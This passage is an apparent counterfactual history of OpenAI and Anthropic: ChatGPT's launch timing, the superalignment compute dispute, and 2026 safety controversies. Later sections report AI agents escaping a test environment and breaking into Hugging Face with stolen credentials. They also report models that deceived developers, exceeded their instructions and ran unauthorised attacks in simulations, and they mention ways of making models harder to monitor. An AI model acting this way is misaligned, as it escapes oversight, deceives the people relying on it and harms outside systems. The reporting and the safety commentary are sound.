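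By the time of the 2023 deal, both companies had more at stake. Microsoft had diverted its own computers to OpenAI and feared being left behind, which would have helped the group. But it was about to invest $10 billion, and would have been reluctant to let a few OpenAI employees decide whether it ever got a product. It seems unlikely that Microsoft would have accepted an unlimited veto, but it might have agreed to a review with a deadline. The safety team could have delayed a model for, say, six months, and then would have had to persuade the board to extend the delay.

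Refusing the $10 billion would have hurt OpenAI far more than refusing the earlier $2 billion. It relied on Microsoft for all its cloud computing, and no other company could have replaced those machines quickly. But Amazon and Google later invested in Anthropic, and if Anthropic had never existed, Amazon in particular might have offered to fund OpenAI instead. Microsoft had worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon as early as 2018. A rival offer could have helped OpenAI negotiate better terms even if it never accepted one, although Microsoft's exclusive rights would have made switching slow and expensive.

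OpenAI would also have had to enforce any better terms. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without completing a safety review it was supposed to carry out. If the group had still held senior posts, someone with authority would have been more likely to find out and complain. But enforcing the terms would have meant withholding the next model from OpenAI's main investor. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which suggests it might have done the same after a complete break.

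In *staying on existing terms*, the group would have had roughly the same influence over the 2021 and 2023 negotiations as it had in 2019, when it could give Altman a list of demands but could not make him insist on them. OpenAI would most likely have signed similar deals. If the group had held a veto that extended to Microsoft, it could plausibly have secured time to test each model before either company sold it. Microsoft would still have expected a product after the tests, and OpenAI would still have needed the revenue.

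## Whether ChatGPT would have been launched later

Before 2021, the group that later founded Anthropic won arguments at OpenAI when agreeing with them meant giving up little, and lost when it meant giving up a lot. It is harder to say which kind of argument a delay to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, would have been. ChatGPT became extremely valuable, but hardly anyone at the company expected that, so delaying it by a few months would have seemed a small sacrifice beforehand.

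### How OpenAI decided to launch

ChatGPT contained little new technology. It used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an improved GPT-3, which had finished training in early 2022, according to the launch announcement by OpenAI (2022). Outside developers had been using the same basic models for almost a year. In January OpenAI had also released InstructGPT, a version that was better at following instructions, and it turned GPT-3.5 into a chatbot in nearly the same way:

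1. People wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same message, and people ranked them.
3. OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings, so that it could score answers automatically.
4. The chatbot practised giving answers that would score well.

The last three steps follow the human-feedback method that Amodei had helped to develop.

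In 2022, some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, according to the Reuters article in Daily Sabah. Officials considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, OpenAI's next large model. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". The instruction confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing GPT-4, Roose wrote in a New York Times column that Picciano reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). The chatbot went online 13 days later. Reuters's sources say the order came from Altman.

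Expectations for ChatGPT were low. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another AI project, Galactica, after three days. Some people at OpenAI thought that a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would bore the public. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Willison (2023). Brockman announced a million users within five days.

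### How OpenAI reviewed it

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people responsible. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, and the researcher Liam Fedus explained that OpenAI wanted the public's help in finding flaws and didn't want to present the chatbot as a great advance. Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) that ChatGPT made things up and "couldn't even do arithmetic".

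Testing lasted longer than the two-week deadline, since beta testers had been using earlier versions for a few months. Before the launch, OpenAI's employees and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and a set of trusted users gave feedback. Schulman said the team worried most about invented facts, and went ahead after "limited evaluations" suggested ChatGPT was somewhat more accurate and safer than other models. Agarwal said ChatGPT produced some unwanted answers, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced. The team therefore applied the same standard as for earlier releases.

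OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4 than ChatGPT. By mid-November 2022, GPT-4 had already gone through months of testing and adjustment, and OpenAI did not release it until March 2023. So the company could still hold back a powerful model for months without the Amodeis there to insist on it. OpenAI treated GPT-4 as a new risk, while it saw ChatGPT as a more convenient version of something it already sold.

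The review of ChatGPT was too narrow in one respect. It compared the chatbot's answers with those of older models, but the launch's largest effect was on other companies. Google declared a "code red" and rushed its own products, and investors looked for more AI companies to fund. No test of ChatGPT's answers could have predicted this. Someone would have had to ask what competitors would do if the chatbot became popular, as Amodei was asking about Claude that same year.

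It is also unclear who at OpenAI could have raised the matter in time. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety jobs, didn't notice the launch, and OpenAI did not tell its board in advance, which directors later held against Altman. Some staff doubted the chatbot was ready, but Altman pressed ahead to beat competitors and see how people would use it, according to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*.

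### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but did not release it. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that training ended that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic may have continued to improve the model between those dates. Its roughly 50 employees were in awe of what they had made, but Amodei decided to keep testing it internally. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

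Its leaders have given several reasons for waiting:

- **Research.** The company said in March 2023 that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research. It had begun to deploy the model only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.
- **Fear of a race.** Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a competition to build bigger and possibly more dangerous systems. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that such an arms race would have left too little time to make them safe, as NDTV reported.
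- **Practical difficulties.** Anthropic had an early version of Claude running in the messaging program Slack by mid-2022. Summify's summary of a 2025 interview with Tom Brown gives two reasons for not launching it: uncertainty about its effect on society, and a lack of the infrastructure needed to serve the public.

The timing of Claude's release suggests that the practical difficulties were real. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by holding Claude back, but it didn't release Claude for another three and a half months. If fear of a race had been its only reason for waiting, it might have launched in December.

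Amodei has become more definite about the cost. In 2024 he said of the decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but called it "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimated that it had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. By 2026 Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". In return, he thought, "probably the world gained a few months".

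These explanations all date from after ChatGPT's success, when a decision not to launch looked far more impressive. In mid-2022 Amodei could see that Claude was powerful, but he couldn't have known that a chatbot would attract a million users in five days, so he probably thought he was giving up less than he can now say he did. Still, a young company that needed money passed up its chance to be first, and that is better evidence of the founders' intentions than anything they have said about OpenAI.

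### Whether the group would have objected to ChatGPT

Amodei's decision to wait before releasing Claude suggests he would have advised OpenAI to wait too. In both cases the company would have been the first to offer the public a chatbot this good, so the argument about starting a race applies equally. *Gods and Demons* also notes that he generally prefers fast development and slow adoption, which is consistent with waiting. Launching ChatGPT did the opposite, since it gave millions of people access to an old model.

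Anthropic's own explanation of Claude's release, however, is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT would have launched later. Anthropic said it released Claude once the gap between Claude and public systems was small enough. OpenAI could have said the same of ChatGPT in November 2022, because GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. If Anthropic's founders had stayed and accepted the sale of GPT-3.5 earlier that year, they would have had a weaker case against releasing it as a chatbot.

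The safety researchers at OpenAI do not seem to have resisted much either. Leike, who helped build ChatGPT, told Heaven that whenever OpenAI had a better model, "we want to put it out and test it", because the real safety problems were very difficult to foresee before people used a system. Amodei's colleagues also believed in learning from experiments, although they could run theirs privately. After two more years at OpenAI, some of them might have come to agree with Leike.

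The group might also have failed to foresee the launch's effects. Almost everyone at OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT, and an executive who expects 100,000 users has little reason to worry about an arms race. The group admired Claude, however, so it might have judged a chatbot's appeal better. Amodei would more likely than not have objected, though perhaps more to the publicity than to the model.

### The rumour of a rival chatbot

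The strongest evidence that the departure affected ChatGPT's launch date is the Reuters report that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot prompted Altman's order. Reuters attributed this to four people familiar with the matter. Hao also reports in *Empire of AI* that the rumours sped up the launch.

Roose's column, published two months after the launch, partly supports this. His sources described the same sudden order and said that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped that people's use of an older model would help them improve the new one. But Roose referred only to "rival companies" and didn't name Anthropic as the cause.

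OpenAI could easily have heard about Claude, which Anthropic was showing to selected partners and researchers in late 2022, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*. People outside both companies suspected a connection early on. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 statement, one commenter reported hearing that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that ChatGPT existed largely because someone at OpenAI had been impressed by Claude. The story is therefore older than the 2026 reporting, but Reuters's sources had also had years to hear it and make it part of their own memories.

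Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. OpenAI went back to the chatbot because, by November, those tools had not caught on with its staff and the success of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI far more popular.

Disappointment with other projects gave OpenAI a reason to revive a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI set a two-week deadline when a better model was nearly ready. If it were the whole explanation, OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT around the same time even without Anthropic. The two explanations fit together if the failure of the alternatives made OpenAI willing to launch a chatbot and the rumour made it hurry. The account in Forbes also came partly from Brockman, who had little reason to tell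 a magazine that Amodei's new company had alarmed OpenAI.

Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have kept to its plan to release GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023. If that meant March, the founders' departure brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. Amodei estimates that holding Claude back gained the world a few months, so rumours of Claude's existence would have undone much of that gain.

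Some participants in the forum discussion still thought Anthropic deserved credit, because it was OpenAI that chose to launch ChatGPT. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't affect whether ChatGPT would have launched later if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

If ChatGPT had launched in March, the public's first experience of such a chatbot would have been with GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one OpenAI used in November. OpenAI would have tested the underlying model more before release, but the launch might have surprised competitors even more.

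### What OpenAI lost by losing builders

The departure could also have delayed ChatGPT, because the people who left were good at building chatbots. Within about 18 months of starting Anthropic, they had one that Amodei considered far more powerful than anything he had seen. With OpenAI's computers and money, they might have finished it sooner.

But a shortage of good models did not delay ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was ready in early 2022, most of a year before OpenAI put it in a public chatbot. OpenAI still had people who knew how to train models on human feedback, including Leike, Ouyang and Lowe, who are all acknowledged in the launch announcement. The departures don't seem to have set back OpenAI's larger models much either. GPT-4 was nearly finished in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release a model that beat it by some measures until Claude 3 in March 2024.

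The group's enthusiasm may have been a bigger loss to OpenAI than its engineering. Anthropic's staff saw in the summer of 2022 that they had made something remarkable, whereas OpenAI's executives shelved their own chatbot a few months later. If Brown and his colleagues had built the Slack version of Claude inside OpenAI, Altman might have realised its value. The group would then have had to persuade him not to release a chatbot that everyone in the company was excited about. If it had failed, OpenAI could have launched in autumn 2022 or even earlier.

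### Who else might have launched a chatbot

OpenAI could have gained only limited time by waiting, since another company might have launched a similar product. It is hard to say when, because the most obvious evidence comes from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google dropped its earlier hesitation and sped up work on more than a dozen AI tools, and the Chinese company Baidu planned to introduce a chatbot in March 2023, but ChatGPT had already transformed the market.

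Meta is better evidence of what competitors would have done without ChatGPT to react to, because it released BlenderBot and Galactica before ChatGPT. It was clearly willing to release language models to the public, but it hadn't yet made one that people wanted to keep using, and two failures in a few months might have made it more cautious. Anthropic had a good enough chatbot, but the company would not have existed if its founders had stayed at OpenAI.

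That leaves Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology. *Supremacy*, a book on the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already imagining assistants across the company's products in 2022. In early 2023 Microsoft introduced a chatbot for its Bing search engine, using what OpenAI described only as one of its next-generation models. Microsoft would have been reluctant to leave that model unused for long. ChatGPT's popularity probably hastened Bing's chatbot too, but Microsoft could have launched a similar one by the middle of 2023 even if OpenAI had offered the public nothing.

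### Estimating the delay

The expected delay is the chance that the group objects to the launch, times the chance that it prevails if it does, times the length of the resulting delay. The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the group objects to the launch and asks for a six-month delay. If it has a 90 per cent chance of prevailing in *staying with a veto*, the expected delay is 0.7 × 0.9 × 6, or about 3.8 months. If it has a 25 per cent chance in *staying on existing terms*, the expected delay is 0.7 × 0.25 × 6, or about one month.

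An expected delay of one month means there is about a five-in-six chance that OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT on schedule and a one-in-six chance that it would have launched six months late. It does not mean that a launch at the end of December was likely. With a veto, the chance of a six-month delay is 63 per cent.

Different evidence should change each number:

- **The chance of an objection** should rise if notes or emails from 2022 show Amodei warning about a race before ChatGPT existed. It should fall if the group turns out to have had no quarrel with the sale of GPT-3.5. At 40 per cent instead of 70, the expected delay with a veto is only 2.2 months.
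- **The chance of prevailing** on existing terms depends on how much Altman wanted the launch. One reason to raise it is that the chatbot was free and few people expected much from it, so delay would have looked cheap. Without Anthropic, the main reason for haste would have been missing too. Raising it to 50 per cent doubles the expected delay to about two months. But Altman was also losing patience with caution. In 2022 OpenAI put many safeguards on DALL-E 2, its image generator, and he was among the executives who found them heavy-handed. Even a veto might have failed here, because Amodei had asked for one over product releases and OpenAI could have insisted that a research preview was not a product.
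- **The length of the delay** has two precedents. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, and Anthropic had been holding Claude for between three and eight months when ChatGPT appeared. Six months is a reasonable middle figure, although OpenAI already had customers and might have found it harder to wait.

A rival's launch would limit the result, because OpenAI would have little reason to go on waiting after it. If a rival launched after three months, the group could win no more than about three months, however strong its veto:

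| When a rival launches | Expected delay with a veto | Expected delay on existing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Not within six months | 3.8 months | About 1 month |
| After three months | 1.9 months | 0.5 months |
| After one month | 0.6 months | 0.2 months |

The calculation so far covers only the delay the group would have argued for inside OpenAI. The absence of the rumour is a separate effect, because it would have changed the starting date for any delay. If there was a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would have waited until March without the rumour, its absence adds an expected delay of 0.6 × 3.5, or 2.1 months. That is about twice the delay the group could have expected to win by arguing on existing terms, but less than it could have won with a veto. Together, the two effects put the launch around the beginning of March 2023 on existing terms and near the end of May with a veto. The later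 date is less reliable, because Microsoft or another company would have had more time to launch first.

If the group had stayed, ChatGPT would more likely have appeared in the spring of 2023 than in November 2022, because a later launch required only that OpenAI keep to its existing plan. The group's skill and enthusiasm could instead have brought the launch forward, particularly if it had no veto. But its members would have had to build a convincing chatbot by the summer of 2022, persuade Altman of its value and then lose the argument about releasing it, all within a few months.

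## What happened to the safety leaders who remained at OpenAI

If the group had stayed, it would have spent the next few years working with the safety researchers who did stay and with those OpenAI hired after the split. What happened to those people is the nearest thing to evidence about *staying on existing terms*. Five of them led safety research or the teams preparing OpenAI for AGI:

| Person | Position | Formal power | What he sought | Result | Left OpenAI |
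|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist; co-led the superalignment team from July 2023 | Directed research; one board vote until November 2023 | Computing power for alignment; later, Altman's removal | Altman returned and Sutskever lost his board seat | May 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment from 2021; co-led the superalignment team | Ran his own team | The computing power OpenAI had promised | OpenAI disbanded the team | May 2024 |
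| John Schulman | Co-founder; took over alignment after Leike | Ran the teams that refine models after their first training | More hands-on alignment research | He went to Anthropic to do it | August 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Advised executives | Better preparation for AGI, and more freedom to publish | OpenAI disbanded his team as he left | October 2024 |
| Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment from September 2024 | Advised staff across the company | Attention to OpenAI's mission | OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 | Stayed, as chief futurist |

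None of the five could block a release alone, so their cases are much weaker evidence about *staying with a veto*.

### The promise of computing power

In spring 2023 Altman talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, then dropped the idea and argued for a team inside OpenAI. That July the company announced the superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people within four years. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which could have been worth more than $1 billion.

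Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, one researcher adds that most of this was on the company's oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained to Murati, by then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

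How far OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. The announcement promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. If that meant a fixed budget spread evenly, the team was due 5 per cent of the 2023 total each year. Had OpenAI's total then doubled, this would have been 2.5 per cent of the new total, only slightly more than the team reportedly got. If it meant a fifth of the 2023 machines for all four years, the team's share after the same doubling should have been 10 per cent. Murati's reported answer to Leike supports the second reading, because if she had thought OpenAI was keeping its promise, she could have told him so.

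Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". In 2023, a researcher who wanted to work on the alignment of very large models had few places to go, and Anthropic was the obvious one. This gave OpenAI a reason to promise the team a generous amount of computing power. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, OpenAI might not have had that reason or made the pledge Leike complained about, but the team might have had no less computing power.

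Leike's title did not guarantee that executives would consult him. In February 2024, many employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman hoped to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a chip company. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike messaged Altman, urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. Amodei had made a similar complaint about the Microsoft contract in 2019.

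Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within days and moved the remaining members elsewhere. The team had existed for about ten months and published some research, including experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one.

Sutskever formally had more authority in July 2023 than Amodei ever had at OpenAI, because he was also a director. But after Altman returned that November, Sutskever lost his board seat and largely stopped working at the company. The team had no senior backer for its last six months, and Leike had to argue for it by himself. Its experience is therefore a poor test of what a safety team could get with steady support from the top. It does show how quickly such support can disappear when the backer falls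 out with the chief executive, and the Amodeis had already fallen out with Altman by 2020.

### Safety rules that the chief executive could override

The staff had more success when they asked for rules. In late 2023 OpenAI was writing its Preparedness Framework, which rates how much a model could help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion, and how much it could act without human control. William Saunders, who had spent three years on the alignment and superalignment teams, describes the internal discussion in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

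The most severe rating, "critical", covered models that could endanger humanity, such as one able to do AI research entirely by itself and set off a runaway cycle of improvement. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be critical. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release any model rated "critical" or "high", the level below, unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted that promise.

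OpenAI had no such model for sale at the time, so the promise required no immediate sacrifice. In that respect, the staff's success resembles those of Amodei's group before 2021. The promise could still have required a large sacrifice later, and Saunders gives OpenAI some credit for making it.

The staff still did not get the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group would advise on whether a model was safe enough, and the chief executive could override it. This was close to the arrangement Amodei had rejected in 2020, with the safety team advising and Altman deciding. Saunders took other proposals to people in power and felt that they ignored him. He resigned a few months before Leike.

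He then discovered that departing employees had to agree not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars. Saunders thought this could undermine the new safety rules, because OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of the advisory group and use the agreement to silence them. OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public. By the time Saunders wrote, many or all of the people who had spoken up about critical models had left.

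In September 2024, four months after Leike publicly criticized OpenAI, the company gave a committee of its directors the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Three and a half years after the split, OpenAI had accepted that someone other than Altman could hold up a launch, but Amodei had wanted the safety team to have that power. The resignations and bad publicity may have done more to bring about the change than years of internal argument, though OpenAI's board had also recently changed.

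### Schulman, Brundage and Achiam

The other three leaders did not leave in protest as Leike did. Schulman took over the alignment work in May 2024 and moved to Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more technical work himself, and that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. Unless he was withholding criticism out of politeness, his departure is only weak evidence that safety leaders lost arguments.

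Brundage is the most relevant of the three because he had worked with Clark and the Amodeis on the release of GPT-2. He stayed for almost four years after they left, eventually leading a team that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither was ready, and that no other leading laboratory was either. He also wanted to publish more freely and to comment on the industry from outside. So someone with views like the group's could tolerate OpenAI for a long time. But Brundage had no feud with Brockman and had not asked for control over releases.

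Achiam's small team had the vaguer job of helping employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and described this as routine reorganisation. Achiam became the company's chief futurist, and his colleagues moved to other teams.

OpenAI disbanded three such teams in less than two years. All three worked on future systems or the company's general direction, and OpenAI could launch its next product without them. The people who tested models before release kept their jobs, because the company needed that work whatever it thought about AGI. The Amodeis' group would have been harder to disband, since its members also built the models.

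### What employees won in 2026

By 2026 safety leaders were no longer the only people at OpenAI pressing for caution. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small number of elite researchers who openly challenged executives and sometimes got their way. Competition for these researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

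One of the disputes was about Brockman's political donations. In 2025, he and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The group had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman called the donation personal, but OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

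*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages, reports that on 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post about the company's political position. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after publication, Brockman told employees that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to donate more, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

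Employees had warned management that the affair was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive researchers to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), a summary of the Semafor article. Such departures were plausible, since some employees pooled more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance, and *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the staff's political donations aligned with Anthropic's side.

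The dispute closely resembles the one in 2017 over raising money from governments. In both cases Brockman supported a plan, employees objected, leaders worried about losing them, and the plan stopped. OpenAI gave up no revenue either time. The second $25 million would have come from the Brockmans, and Leading the Future had already received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

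Employees also say that they helped turn OpenAI from opposing AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. This support could burden the company, since it will have to obey the laws it supports. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate but based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Executives had other reasons to change course, because public hostility to AI was growing and some regulation had come to look inevitable.

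The largest demonstration of the staff's views was a petition published after a serious accident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for information they needed for a task. About a week later, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition about the possibility that AI would soon automate AI research. It argued that competition prevented any company or country from slowing such work alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it.

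About a third of the petition's 1,171 signatories (394) worked at OpenAI, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Amodei, Clark, Kaplan and Olah signed from Anthropic, as did Leike. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the petition from their official accounts.

Management agreed with the petition, so it wasn't a victory over management. The signatories also asked for the means to slow down later, not for OpenAI to delay anything now. But the petition is good evidence about opinion inside the company. More than five years after the split, the people running OpenAI's research publicly shared one of Amodei's main worries. If he had stayed, he would have had allies on this question by 2026, and they came to their view without him at the company.

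### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI made a more costly decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) notes that it was expected in ChatGPT and Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It also tended to go beyond what people had asked without asking them first, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

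OpenAI announced the cancellation of Astra 6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves credit, particularly because it had also paused development of other models over similar concerns. Jackson argues that the cancellation was not a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about AI safety.

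This dispute ended with OpenAI giving up sales for the sake of safety, which none of the known disputes from 2017 to 2020 did. The Amodeis were long gone by then, so the outcome, like the months of testing before GPT-4, counts against the idea that OpenAI could only have been cautious with them there.

The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and planned to build later versions on the same base model it had used for GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra was not especially safe. The British government's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it invented identities to deceive software developers.

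Safety and commercial interest also overlapped more than they had when OpenAI decided to sell GPT-3. A company that lets an AI agent use its computers doesn't want one that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a similar accident with a newly released model could have harmed OpenAI far more than a missed launch. The cancellation shows that safety staff could stop a product when its faults were measurable and customers would have minded them too. A worry like Amodei's about starting a race in 2022 was much harder to test, and acting on it would have helped OpenAI's competitors.

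### Three dismissals

Days after the cancellation, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular.

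A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side in a letter to the three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied leaking information to the press about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. Each also answered a separate accusation:

- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that the company had asked to investigate the break-in. He said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it while he worked.
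- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of trouble. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

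The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, to avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They worried most that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody knew what was allowed.

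OpenAI replied the next day that it had parted ways with them after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

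Without those details, we can't tell who is right. A company investigating a break-in by its own agents has good reason to control what information is shared outside, and the researchers could have broken a rule in good faith. But OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher over outside contacts. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team for sharing information, and he too said he had removed anything sensitive.

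The three might have kept their jobs if Daniela Amodei had still been vice president of safety and policy. She might have made the rules clearer beforehand or insisted on a warning first. However, Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety was the person who told him the company no longer trusted him. Like any senior safety executive, Amodei would have had to keep the company's secrets and answer to its chief executive.

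David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his colleagues as intelligent people who tried to make good choices. But he complained that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take proper care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where several layers of protection keep one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its tests and working more with outsiders. Robinson's criticism was much the same as Leike's had been, even though OpenAI had just cancelled a launch.

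### How far the comparison holds

The group that left had advantages none of these people had. Leike had to ask the chief technology officer for chips. Amodei, as vice president of research, would have helped decide who got them, and his colleagues ran the training projects that used the most. A safety team reporting to him would probably have received more than 1 or 2 per cent. It might still have received less than 20 per cent, because Amodei's own projects, like GPT-3, needed enormous computing power.

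Anthropic's founders also acted together, while the later leaders resigned over several months for different reasons, and OpenAI could replace or reassign people after each departure. Seven senior people threatening to leave on the same day, including those who knew how to train the next model, would have been a bigger problem. But the founders were in that position in December 2020, and OpenAI still refused them the veto.

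People who stayed in 2020, or joined afterwards, may also have been more accommodating than those who left. Leike and his colleagues who arrived in 2021 knew about the split and took the job anyway. Leike was also comfortable with releasing ChatGPT to learn about its problems. More demanding people might have won more concessions, but they would have quarrelled with Altman sooner. So the comparison is a better guide to what patient people could achieve at OpenAI than to how long the Amodeis would have lasted.

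The split also weakened those who remained. The safety staff lost the executives who had supervised them, as well as sympathetic engineers on other teams. Some people reportedly left around the same time because they expected safety research to be harder without Amodei. Four of the alignment team's seven members were still at OpenAI in 2022, but Leike had to rebuild the team under managers who had been on the other side of the dispute or had stayed out of it. If Leike failed partly because the Amodeis had gone, we can't conclude from his failure that they would have failed if they had stayed.

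The evidence is also incomplete. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from criticising the company, which probably hid some of the safety staff's defeats. Their successes are easy to miss too, because the press usually reports resignations but seldom reports that a researcher persuaded a product team to fix a fault.

Most of these differences suggest that the group would have done better than those who stayed. They matter most for decisions that a head of research controls, such as staffing, computing power and how long to test a model, and less for decisions that were Altman's or depended on investors. Even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't change those for long. If the group had stayed under its existing terms, it would probably have given safety researchers more resources for as long as it could still work with Altman.

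### Whether people would have left without Anthropic

Only two of the five leaders went to Anthropic. Leike joined within two weeks of resigning, and Schulman moved there directly.

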